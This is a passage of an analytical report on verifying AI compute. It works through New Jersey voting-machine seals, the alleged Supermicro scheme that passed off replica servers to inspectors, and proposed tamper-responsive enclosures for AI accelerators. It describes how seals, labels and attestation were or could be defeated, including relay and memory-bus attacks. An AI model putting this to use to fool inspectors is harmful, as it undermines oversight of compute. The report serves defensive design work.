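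The vote-counting program was stored on three memory chips that plugged into sockets on a circuit board. A metal cover with ten screws protected the board, and the cabinet around it had a cheap lock. Appel had never picked a lock before, but with practice he opened this one in 13 seconds on average. He could replace a chip and close the machine again in under seven minutes. One chip with a fraudulent program was enough to alter the results of that election and later ones until somebody found it. The program could count correctly during tests and falsify totals only in a real election, and the machine had no cryptographic check to detect the change.

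Many people could get near the machines. They weighed over 200 pounds each, so trucks delivered them to school gymnasiums and church basements up to a week before an election and collected them in the week after. Appel's paper has photographs of machines unattended in such places. Between elections, a warehouse employee might have access to 500 or more. Technicians also had to take off the metal cover every year or two to reach the backup batteries underneath.

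As a better safeguard, a 2005 law required every machine to produce a paper record by January 2008, but the legislature postponed the deadline twice and in March 2009 suspended it until money was available, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Assemblyman Reed Gusciora v. Christopher J Christie* (2013). Meanwhile, the state had to protect the machines' chips, which Appel reported in September 2008 he could easily replace. Judge Linda Feinberg asked how the state would secure the machines for that November's presidential election. The state answered a few weeks later with more seals, as Appel recalls in *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

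### Six sets of seals

Before then, the only seal was a plastic strap through the results cartridge. The cover over the circuit board had a hole for a seal, marked "DO NOT REMOVE", but Appel found no seal there on the machines he saw in two counties. The strap did not protect the chips. In two counties it was flexible enough for the cover to come off with the strap in place. Poll workers also removed the strap on election night, and the machine stayed in the gymnasium for days without it.

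For November 2008 the state added a metal cup over one of the screws, a wire seal through the hole and three pieces of adhesive tape. Appel, who had no experience with such seals, wrote on Freedom to Tinker, a blog from the same Princeton centre, that he defeated them all after about a day of thinking and experimenting in his basement workshop. He defeated the wire seal in 50 seconds the first time he tried it on a real machine, and removed the tape in two minutes. The cup had its serial number on only one of its two parts, the weakness that *Choosing Seals* warns against.

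Appel reported these results on 1 December, and the state abandoned all four types of seal. It proposed a smaller cup, a plastic padlock, another strap and a different tape, which might also carry a mark visible only in ultraviolet light. The manufacturer would not engrave serial numbers on the smaller cup, so Appel says it was not a seal. He took about two days to design and make tools to defeat the new set. In court he removed and replaced every seal in less than 45 minutes, which includes the seven minutes he would have needed with no seals present. Feinberg's opinion gives the time as two hours and 45 minutes, which Appel calls a mistake.

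He also handed the judge two of the padlocks and told her that he had tampered with one of them. "For the record, I can't see any difference," she said. By the time she wrote her opinion she knew the method, and she described the damage as visible, "albeit subtle". An inspector who also knew the method would have had a fair chance of catching him, but the state had not planned any training. The state never used this set of seals in an election.

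The fourth set, in March 2009, had glue in the cups and padlocks and a much stickier tape. Robert Giles, the state's director of elections, ruined nine pieces of the tape before he applied one successfully, and even the good ones had gaps that an inspector could mistake for tampering. The adhesive also stayed on the metal when anyone peeled the tape off, as a technician changing batteries would have to do. Johnston demonstrated the solvents needed to clean it, and the fumes forced the judge's clerk to leave the courtroom.

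Johnston defeated all of these seals in court as well. The state now proposed six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine, but Johnston had never seen more than three on one system, even in nuclear safeguards. He testified that so many seals reduced security, because an inspector could not give much attention to any of them and training would be more complicated.

Three months after the last witness testified, a supplier announced that the state had chosen its products. Appel doubts that this fifth set of seals ever existed, since the state still hadn't selected its seals a year later. The sixth was a plan that the state drew up in 2010 under a court order, and as of late September it didn't specify any seals.

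The seals did slow the attack. Replacing the chips in 500 machines in a warehouse would take one person about 58 hours without seals and 375 hours, or a little over nine working weeks, at the pace of Appel's courtroom demonstration. But Appel had little practice, and an insider has months between elections. The state spent weeks choosing and buying each new set of seals, while Appel took about a day to defeat the second set and about two days to defeat the third.

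### Who checked the seals

Poll workers were supposed to cut the strap when voting ended, write its serial number on the results form and send both to the county. Appel examined 50 forms from the February 2008 primary. Half had a seal number, and on the rest the space was blank or contained the voting machine's number. That November, he and a team of observers watched five precincts close. In about half, the workers did not know what to do with the seals, and in two they left the seals on the floor.

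Poll workers had little preparation for checking the seals. They earned $200 for a 15-hour day and had two hours of training to cover everything involved in running a polling place. Manuals from three counties did not explain what the seals were for or how to check them. Workers had no list of the correct seal numbers, so any comparison had to happen later at the county office. Appel concludes from the blank forms that the counties did not take the checks seriously. Although the trial dealt at length with seals, election officials did not testify about how they kept the records.

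Training would not have completely removed the difficulty. Avi Rubin, a computer security researcher who experimented with the tamper tape used in elections, thought he could tell peeled tape from untouched tape "with great effort and concentration". The election judges he watched did not take that much care, according to his account in CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*.

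Even with only half the seal numbers recorded, the counties would almost certainly have caught anyone who fitted wrongly numbered seals to ten machines, if the gaps were random and the counties had compared every number they received. But no county clerk ever refused to certify an election because seal numbers were missing. A dishonest poll worker could therefore hide a wrong number by leaving the space blank, and the form would look like half the others. An inspectorate need not check every seal, but it should follow up missing results for the seals it meant to check.

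### The ruling and what followed

The state's defence did not depend on perfect seals. Its expert, Michael Shamos, agreed with Appel that routine pre-election testing would not detect a fraudulent program, but nobody could point to an election in which someone had used one. Feinberg largely ruled for the state in February 2010. She wrote that no witness had shown a hack of the machine outside "a controlled academic setting", according to PCWorld's *NJ Judge Issues Mixed Order on Use of E-voting Machines* (2010). The appeal judges later agreed that she could consider that Appel had the machine for a month, with a team of experts working long hours.

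That objection is fair about writing a false program, but one person has to do that only once. Fitting the chip, the step that seals were meant to expose, took minutes. Three decades of use without any known tampering is some evidence that none occurred, but it is weaker evidence because nobody was examining the seals and there was no paper record to compare with the totals.

Feinberg did accept Johnston's argument about the protocol. She thought the new seals would improve security, but she ordered the state to write rules for their use, including a training curriculum and standard procedures for recording serial numbers. She also required criminal background checks on people who worked with the machines, according to Verified Voting's *Judge orders expert review of voting machines in New Jersey*.

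The state missed the deadline of 6 July 2010. Later that month it submitted a plan for hiring a trainer and what Appel describes as a draft table of contents for a protocol. In September it submitted another version, which still didn't name particular seals, and the judge gave the state ten more days. She closed the case in June 2011. According to Appel in *Appeal filed in NJ voting-machines lawsuit*, on Freedom to Tinker, the state never complied and the judge gave up.

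On appeal, however, Giles certified that since the final order the state had trained 143 county employees, checked their criminal records and installed a computerised system to track every machine and its seals. Johnston had asked for this sort of protocol. The Appellate Division recorded the claim without examining how well the system worked, and upheld most of Feinberg's ruling in September 2013. New Jersey's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2014, as Election Law @ Moritz's *Gusciora v. Christie* notes.

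The appeal judges sent back one issue, the testing of machines before elections, because of a mistake in Cumberland County in 2011. An administrator had swapped two pairs of candidates when programming a machine, so each pair received the other's votes. Technicians tested the machine and missed the error. The losers found out only because the electorate was tiny and more than 28 people swore that they had voted for them. The judges wrote that with 10,000 votes, nobody would have discovered the error. Seals could not have helped, since the chips were genuine and the machine worked as the administrator had programmed it. Evidence from outside the computer, in this case the voters' memories, exposed the error. Appel wants paper ballots and random hand counts to provide such evidence, much as the IAEA wants to be able to measure nuclear material again when a seal fails.

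### From voting machines to AI servers

Like the voting machine, an AI server has a circuit board in a metal cabinet, with removable parts that determine what the machine does or reports. Both are used in large numbers of identical units, with 11,000 voting machines in New Jersey and 12,500 chassis in the earlier data centre example, and technicians have a legitimate reason to open them. New Jersey's election officials applied, checked and removed their own seals, and the IAEA does not let a facility's operator do all three. Appel argues that voters and losing candidates need the seals' assurance most, and that officials have a conflict of interest because the votes may remove the government they work for.

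A data centre would face a much stronger adversary than the one Appel assumed, who was reasonably good with simple tools and could find samples of the seals online. Campaigns have plenty of money, but he thought they would be limited by how many people could join a fraud before word got out. A government can punish its staff for talking, and it has better workshops than Appel had. But an international inspectorate would choose its seals more carefully than a county and employ people whose job is to check them. Attestation would also make a substitute accelerator harder to pass off than a false memory chip in a voting machine.

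Data centre repairs might be no more frequent than openings of voting machines. If technicians change batteries every year or two, 11,000 voting machines need between 5,500 and 11,000 openings a year, compared with the 2,000 accelerator repairs assumed earlier for the data centre. Repairs to fans, power supplies and memory would add to the 2,000. The timing differs more. A county can change a whole warehouse's batteries between elections with an observer present, whereas servers can fail on any day and the operator loses money until someone fixes them. Sequoia could have avoided most of its openings by putting the batteries outside the cover, as the designers of the EOSS seal did. Server makers could do the same with the parts that fail most often.

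Even perfect seals would have left other ways into the machine. Johnston's group at Argonne altered the voting machine's front button panel, which is outside the main cabinet. Other researchers ran their own software through a cartridge port that no seal covered. Feinberg refused to hear Johnston's evidence on the front panel, partly because the plaintiffs could have raised it earlier. A host could similarly use a server's network ports and management controller without touching the lid, so an inspectorate has to list these routes before it decides where the seals go.

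Appel also describes an attacker who cuts the seals only to cast doubt on the election, without opening anything. In a data centre this could be an employee with a grievance or a faction that wants the agreement to collapse. The host could also cut several hundred seals itself, blame vandals and use the confusion to hide the few machines it had opened. The inspectorate and the host would need to agree in advance which machines must stop until someone has examined them, and who pays for the lost time.

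## The moved labels in the Supermicro export case

Appel showed that one expert could quickly change the chips in a voting machine, but nobody is known to have done it to commit fraud in an election. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors say that people set out to fool inspections of AI servers to make money. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of three people over about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia accelerators. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

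Most of the details are still allegations. Sun's guilty plea does not establish every detail of the indictment, and it proves nothing against Liaw or Chang. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he made a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

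### Real servers out, replicas in

Sending advanced accelerators, or servers containing them, to China requires a US export licence. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the defendants allegedly avoided this requirement. Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth of servers were sent this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

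Supermicro's compliance staff had to be satisfied that Company-1 was keeping the servers. They put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

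The auditors also expected to see servers, so the group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. It staged some of them for a company audit in August 2025. In December the US Department of Commerce planned a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker unpacked some of the August replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas into Supermicro's own boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. According to the indictment, Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

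It is not clear that the officer believed him. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection. In a letter Supermicro (2026) published in March, chief executive Charles Liang wrote that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team, but he had an interest in presenting the company as one of the victims.

### What the stickers identified

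A serial number helps an inspector only if it links a sales record to the right object. In this case, the sticker had to stay on its server, and the server had to contain the accelerators that Supermicro had sold. But someone could remove the sticker, and nothing on the outside of the server showed what was inside.

Accounts differ on where the stickers came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, reporting on the charges in March, wrote that the group used hair dryers to move labels and serial numbers from the real machines to the dummies. In their press release, prosecutors describe Sun and the broker removing and attaching labels but do not say that any came from real servers. The real machines had already gone to China by December, so any labels taken from them were probably removed earlier. The two men may also have been changing the numbers on the replicas to match a different list from the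 one used in August.

The remedy depends on whether someone reuses a genuine label or prints a copy. A label that tears when peeled is harder to reuse, but it does nothing against printed copies. Making the label hard to copy stops forgers, but someone could still reuse it if it peels off whole. New Jersey's adhesive tapes did badly at preventing reuse.

The boxes may have misled inspectors too. The real servers allegedly left in unmarked packaging, so Supermicro's own boxes were presumably available for the replicas. An inspector would then have seen a genuine box with a plausible number on it. On the Los Alamos scale this is a type 1 defeat, which would fool an inspector who reads labels and counts boxes but not one who plugs in a machine.

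### What safeguards features would have changed

A unique identifier would have exposed the replicas. If Supermicro had mixed reflective particles into a patch on every chassis, as Sandia did with the body of the COBRA seal, and photographed each patch before shipping, a replica with the right number would have had the wrong pattern. The group's easiest way around this would have been to keep the genuine chassis in the warehouse and send the accelerator boards to China in other enclosures. The identifier therefore has to be part of the accelerator, because that is the part worth smuggling.

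A label that loses its key when lifted, like Sandia's SecuritySeal, would have prevented anyone from reusing the real stickers. It would still show only which chassis it was on, not what the chassis contained.

A loop seal through the lid of each chassis, closed at the factory, would have covered the contents as well. The servers were supposedly in storage, so nobody would have needed to open them for repairs. The group would have had to move thousands of seals from real servers to replicas without leaving traces. At the Los Alamos median time per seal, one practised person could move 5,000 seals in about 60 hours, which is little work for a scheme worth billions. Better seals would take longer, but if the charges against Liaw and Chang are true, two conspirators worked for the company issuing the seals and might have been able to get duplicates.

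An active seal would have given an earlier warning. If a server had left for China with one of Sandia's RMSA seals on it, the seal would have gone out of its receiver's range and missed a routine message within a day. For the servers that left in April and May 2025, that is about seven months before the Commerce inspection. The group could have sent the receiver along with the servers and connected it in China, so the inspectorate would also have needed a way to check the receiver's location.

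An enclosure would have added the least protection, because stickers were the only obstacle and the group had no need to make a hole in a genuine chassis. Enclosures become useful once seals and identifiers force a cheat to empty genuine servers and close them again. An enclosure that computes a key from its own walls is an exception, because a replica could not produce the key.

In the simplest remedy, the inspector would request an attestation that includes a fresh random number and check its signature against the manufacturer's list of chips sold to that customer. A replica without a working chip cannot produce the attestation, and a recording of an old one fails because the number is new each time.

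A better replica could contain a small computer that forwards the question to the real chip in China and passes back the answer. The round trip over 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre would add about 30 milliseconds, which an inspector might not notice if the chip's own response time varies. The inspector could reduce this risk by first disconnecting the machine from every network and checking it for a hidden radio. The inspector also needs enough power to start a server, which a warehouse may not have beside every stack of boxes.

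The inspector would not need to test every server. If all the servers in a warehouse were replicas, one test would be enough. If only a tenth were, testing 29 servers chosen at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one replica.

Even a perfect answer proves only that the chip was there that day, and the customer could ship the server the next day. Safeguards inspectors deal with this by measuring an item and then sealing it, and the same approach would work for servers in storage. Export inspections are usually less ambitious, since the officer wants to know where the goods are and does not plan to return every month.

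### When the host arranges the visit

These devices help only if the inspector uses them. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports the indictment's allegation that during one audit, an auditor was off-site enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for while Sun took photographs and videos of the staged servers for him. New Jersey's poll workers were untrained, but this auditor, if the account is true, left the inspection to the party being inspected. Even if every chassis had carried a unique identifier, Sun could still have sent him pictures of a few genuine ones.

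The host can also undermine an inspection without corrupting anyone, by controlling which boxes the inspector opens. Prosecutors say Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access. Suppose the group had kept 50 real servers and put them in front of 5,000 replicas. An inspector who chose ten boxes at random would almost certainly have found a replica, but if Company-1 had chosen the ten, all of them could have passed the strictest test available. At an assumed price of $300,000 a server, the 50 would have cost $15 million, a small expense in a $2.5 billion scheme. The right to choose at short notice which boxes to open therefore helps an inspector more than most improvements to the label would.

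Some evidence comes from outside the host's warehouse. At the same assumed price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers. If each held eight B200 accelerators running at full power, the accelerators alone would draw about 80 megawatts. An auditor who received a lease for that much data-centre space could ask the electricity supplier whether the site was using the power. If the customer said the machines were still in boxes, the auditor could ask why it had bought thousands of servers and left them idle.

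The camera footage is the best evidence against Sun that prosecutors have published. It recorded the staging itself, which no check of the finished replicas could do. Prosecutors do not say in their press release who ran the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. If nobody looked at it until after the inspection, it helped the prosecution but not the Commerce officer. An inspectorate would need to control the cameras itself and have someone watch the recordings.

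The manufacturer also had a conflict of interest as an inspector because it earned money from every server it approved, whereas the IAEA has no share in the sale of the fuel it inspects. Supermicro's compliance staff placed holds, but they worked for the same company as the people allegedly trying to lift them. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, recalls that a board inquiry in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. By her reading of the court records, the alleged scheme was already running. Documents that the conspirators had prepared to look correct would have looked correct to that inquiry too.

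### What has changed since

Supermicro's response has been mainly about people and procedures. It cut its ties with all three defendants, and its independent directors commissioned an investigation by outside lawyers and accountants. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that the investigators had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies, and its board adopted every recommendation for strengthening export compliance. It did not publish the recommendations or announce any change to its labels or to the way auditors check a customer's machines. The unpublished measures could include a new kind of label, but it would be of little use unless customers and inspectors knew about it.

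Other authorities are still investigating. Taiwan detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July, according to Gerut. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating Supermicro, and complained of limited cooperation, which the company disputes. In a similar case, US prosecutors charged a California man in early October with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

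Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, describes proposed legislation that would require location-tracking technology in advanced chips and give Congress more power to review exports to rival nations. Industry leaders doubt the legislation would stop smuggling. Nvidia argues that diverted servers tend not to last, because they get no official support or software updates.

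Location tracking would avoid the weakness of the stickers, because the report comes from the restricted chip itself. It would also have worked without anyone visiting the warehouse. But a smuggler's customer can keep a server off the internet so that the chip reports nothing. The exporter would have to treat a missing report as a reason to send an inspector, who would again need to choose which boxes to open.

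## Enclosures proposed for accelerator boards

Attestation would have exposed the replicas in the Supermicro case, because they had no working chip inside. It is weaker against a host that has genuine servers and can work on them unobserved for months. In 2025 a team at KU Leuven extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers with limited access to the motherboard and a module that cost less than 50 euros. Another attack that year, TEE.fail, broke the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators, according to SecurityWeek.

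Both teams attacked trusted execution environments, which processor makers sell as a way to run software safely on a computer that somebody else controls. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the promised protections include data privacy, data integrity and correct computation. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD planned no fix because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. That limit is tolerable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider not to attack its own machines. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion owns the building, so a processor that can't withstand physical attack needs something else to prevent physical access to it.

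### What goes inside

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, based on an idea by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) listed a secure enclosure among the components. ARIA, a British government research funder, then commissioned three longer reports, which appeared in April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a housing that contains an AI chip, all of its memory and a guarantee processor that checks the chip's work. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything else, so it can read, encrypt and sign whatever goes in or out. It could certify, for example, that a host trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing how much it used.

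Which traffic needs encryption depends on what the housing encloses, because a host can tap any cable outside it. In their technical report, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic with neighbouring accelerators would take about 3 percent of its computing capacity, and encrypting all its traffic with its own memory about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits might do the encryption more efficiently, but keeping the memory inside the housing is simpler, especially as it already shares a package with the chip.

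An enclosure around the accelerators alone would not have stopped the TEE.fail attack, which targeted the memory of the server's main processor. Nvidia's attestation relied on that processor. FlexHEG avoids the problem because a processor inside the housing signs the attestation statements. A cheaper design that kept Nvidia's own attestation would have to enclose the main processor and its memory too, which means most of the chassis.

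An enclosure could also surround a tray of accelerators, a rack or even a whole data centre. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design because they need not fit one particular accelerator. However, an intruder who gets into a large one reaches more accelerators at once. The inspectorate must also supervise the closing of any enclosure or have someone it trusts do it. Otherwise a host could put an altered board inside before the sensors start working, or divert some boards without ever enclosing them.

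### What happens when someone breaks in

When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure wipes the secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the private key that signs statements, so the accelerator can no longer produce signed proof about itself. Johnston's anti-evidence seals also erased a secret when someone tampered with them, but the machine they guarded did not use that secret.

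Erasing a key in response to tampering is useful only if someone notices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. Without the signal, a host could report an opened accelerator as broken and keep using it elsewhere.

The second, optional response is to make the accelerator permanently unusable. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this. A charged capacitor could apply too high a voltage to critical parts. This needs no change to the chip, so it suits existing hardware. Designers of new chips could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that can close only once, and have the chip work only if the right ones are open. The most experimental idea is a layer of reactive material that burns out part of the chip.

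A host state would reasonably worry that someone else could set off the tamper response. To prevent remote triggering, Petrie and colleagues separate the detection and response circuits from the guarantee processor, which accepts software updates. A battery keeps the sensors running when the host cuts the power.

### When evidence is enough

Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, who cheats only if nobody is likely to notice, from an overt one, who is willing to break the agreement openly. When an agreement only requires a state to show what it has done, they treat the state as covert. A state that didn't mind being caught would have no reason to deceive the inspectors.

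Evidence of tampering can deter a covert adversary because forbidden training would require tampering with many accelerators. Suppose a host needs to tamper with 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in the data centre described earlier, or 125 of its 12,500 chassis. If inspectors examined 300 chassis at random and never missed an opening, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they missed half the openings, they would need to examine about 600. Imperfect enclosures can therefore be useful, provided inspectors choose the sample themselves and examine it carefully.

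This argument fails when opening one enclosure is enough, as it may be for a spy who wants to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Finding the hole a month later doesn't undo the theft. Shared keys create the same problem. In the FlexHEG scheme for encrypted communication, each accelerator holds keys from the accelerators that send it data, so an intruder who opened one could forge messages from several others. Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting such forgery with occasional checks that use private keys, which accelerators never share.

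Evidence of tampering cannot make an adversary who is willing to be caught keep promises about future use. Expiring licences might help. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received a new licence or update every three months, for example, and inspectors could withhold it after finding a damaged enclosure. But a host that has opened the enclosure may have removed or bypassed the part that checks the licence. Licensing therefore needs an enclosure that disables the accelerator before the host can reach that part, at least against a determined state.

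### Sensors borrowed from cryptographic hardware

The sensing methods come mainly from hardware security modules, small computers that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys. Their makers can apply for certification under FIPS 140, an American standard whose highest security level is 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They were unsure how well the devices would resist attack by a state.

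Researchers once extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, by exploiting its software interface and leaving the cover alone. The attack is therefore little evidence of how well the cover works, but it shows that a sound housing does not protect secrets that can be extracted through the device's software interface.

The simplest cover is the conductive mesh described earlier, whose electrical resistance changes if a drill or blade breaks a track. Closely spaced tracks leave less room for a thin tool to pass through. Other covers have a conductor that winds back and forth around the housing, and the module measures its capacitance, the electric charge it stores at a given voltage. Capacitance can change when someone displaces or damages the cover, even if no track breaks completely.

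A capacitive cover can also serve as the physical unclonable function described earlier, which gives the device its key without storing it. This is harder on a working accelerator because the measurements drift as the housing heats and cools. The device has to correct these small errors or it will lose its key whenever the workload changes. But a small hole also causes a small error, which the correction could hide. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) proposes a coding scheme intended to correct ordinary drift without also correcting errors caused by damage. A coolant leak or a failed fan would severely test any such scheme.

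The key is also exposed each time the device rebuilds it, because it passes through wires and registers inside the housing, where a skilled attacker with laboratory equipment might read it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the parts so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the cover that produces the key.

Radio sensing covers the whole volume instead of the walls. A transmitter inside the housing sends signals, a receiver records how they bounce off the contents, and a tool pushed through a vent changes the pattern. This would suit a server, whose housing needs holes. However, the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had detected only metal probes when they wrote, and an intruder could use a plastic or ceramic tool, which usually disturbs radio waves less. A server also has spinning fans, and a sensor trained to ignore them may ignore other small movements.

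Extra sensors can detect light, radiation, odd voltages or sudden changes of temperature. Petrie and Aarne favour a distributed network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one.

The makers of the level 4 devices publish little about their protective features, partly because secrecy makes an attack slower, but a treaty might not allow that secrecy. Two rival states could not both rely on a cover whose workings only one of them knew. Petrie and colleagues want a fully open design, so that every party can check it for hidden functions. The states could instead publish most of the design and keep some of it confidential, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests for verification in general, but the host would want to know that the confidential part wasn't a listening device. No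 maker has shown that an open design can match the record of the secret ones.

That record may also make the covers look stronger than they are, because few outsiders seem to have had the chance to attack the best ones. Baker and colleagues interviewed a hardware security expert who said that researchers had broken the security guarantees of every such module they obtained. Here the term includes the protected regions inside ordinary chips, and many known breaks, like that of the IBM module, did not involve opening a cover.

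### Heat, coolant and cables

A hardware security module is a small computer on a card and gives off little heat, whereas an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne discuss two places to put the enclosure's boundary, and both cause difficulties.

The first position for a cover is between the face of the chip and its cooler, where the chip's heat has to pass through it. If 1,200 watts flow through 16 square centimetres, roughly the area of the silicon, an ordinary plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick would create a temperature difference of about 375 °C, which no chip would survive. A film that conducts heat 25 times better would reduce the difference to 15 °C. That is possible, but it uses up some of the margin that cooling engineers work hard to gain. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that a cover in this position must be very thin and conduct heat very well.

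If the cooler goes inside as well, the enclosure needs openings for air or liquid, and air needs much larger ones. In the earlier example, fans push half a cubic metre of air a second through a chassis of eight B200s. At 5 metres a second, that air needs a vent of about 1,000 square centimetres, more than half the front of a large chassis, and another of the same size at the back. Water that warms by 10 °C could remove the same heat at about 14 litres a minute, through a pipe 14 millimetres wide.

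For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the housing, and a radio sensor that registers any change in the foam's shape. The foam would resist the airflow, so the fans would have to work harder. It would also collect dust, and cleaning it without raising an alarm might be difficult. For liquid cooling, the housing could contain a closed loop that passes heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger at the housing wall. The building's water would never enter the housing, but technicians could not reach a leak or a failed pump inside.

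Liquid cooling is becoming more common, which should make accelerator boards easier to enclose. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes an air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, successors to the B200, and a liquid-cooled version half as tall. The 72-chip rack comes only with liquid cooling. An inspectorate would still have to deal with air-cooled machines for years, because operators have already installed so many.

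Cables also need openings, though much smaller ones, and hardware is now more likely to encrypt the signals they carry. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, announced at the start of 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. An enclosure could then stop at the edge of a tray without exposing what travels between trays. But TEE.fail compromised data that was already encrypted, so an inspectorate should have specialists attack the new rack before relying on it.

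Petrie and Aarne do not include vibration among their 25 design goals for the system, although fans and pumps shake a chassis for years. The movement could crack a fine conductive track, and loose parts could disturb a radio sensor. Testers would have to run an enclosure on a working server for months to find out how often this happens.

### Repairs, false alarms and cost

This report has assumed that 2 percent of accelerators need hands-on repair each year. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If all 466 were unexpected, that is about 360 hardware problems, or 15 for every 100 accelerators in a year. Many of these probably ended with a restart, and some would have been in cables or other parts. If one in eight needed a technician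 to open the machine, the rate would match the assumed 2 percent.

If an enclosure may never be reopened, about 10 percent of its accelerators would be dead after five years at an annual failure rate of 2 percent, and more than half at 15 percent. The problem is smallest for small enclosures, because a technician can replace one faulty unit without opening its housing and send it away for examination.

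A false alarm in a tamper-evident enclosure is a nuisance, but in a tamper-responsive one it could destroy the hardware. Suppose each enclosure has ten independent sensors, any of which can trigger the response, and each sensor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 years on average. Each enclosure would then have a false alarm every 1,000 years on average. A data centre with 12,500 chassis would lose 12 or 13 of them a year, or about 100 accelerators. At the $300,000 per server assumed earlier, that would cost $3.75 million a year, which an operator spending billions might accept. If the sensors gave false alarms ten times as often, the data centre would lose about 1 percent of its hardware every year.

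A cooling failure would be worse, because thousands of enclosures might respond at once if they treat a sudden rise in temperature as an attack. Designers could require two sensors of different kinds to agree, but an attacker would then need to fool fewer sensors. Designers could also erase the keys at the first alarm and disable the chip only after a second. The operator would still have to wait for someone to load new keys, but would not have to buy new accelerators.

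The FlexHEG reports give no price for an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a 1 to 2 percent increase in data-centre costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent with strong political support. On a $300,000 server, 2 percent is $6,000 and 5 percent is $15,000. That money has to cover the housing, sensors, guarantee processor and any cooling changes. Losing 1 percent of the hardware to false alarms each year would use up the 5 percent budget within five years.

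### Where the prototypes stand

The company TamperSec wants to sell such enclosures. In a job advert on the online forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes a product that prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, to stop an intruder from stealing data or models or disabling governance features on the chip. The company was hiring engineers to design the sensor layers. The advert contains no test results, and no independent test of the enclosure appears to be public.

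Other groups have built parts of a system. PL Network lists a team that is designing open, tamper-proof hardware for running AI, has shown prototypes at workshops and has philanthropic seed funding. At BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, researchers presented a method of making a GPU destroy itself using off-the-shelf products, which they described as ready for immediate use. The method covers the response to tampering, so it depends on a sensor that detects tampering reliably. An early FlexHEG prototype measured an accelerator's power consumption, which tested part of the guarantee processor's job and left the enclosure for later work.

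Petrie and Aarne thought two to ten person-years would be enough to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators. This was the first of four projects that they expected to cost $10 million to $100 million in total. They wanted the work finished within one to three years and the result tested by specialists trying to break it. For comparison, Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds.

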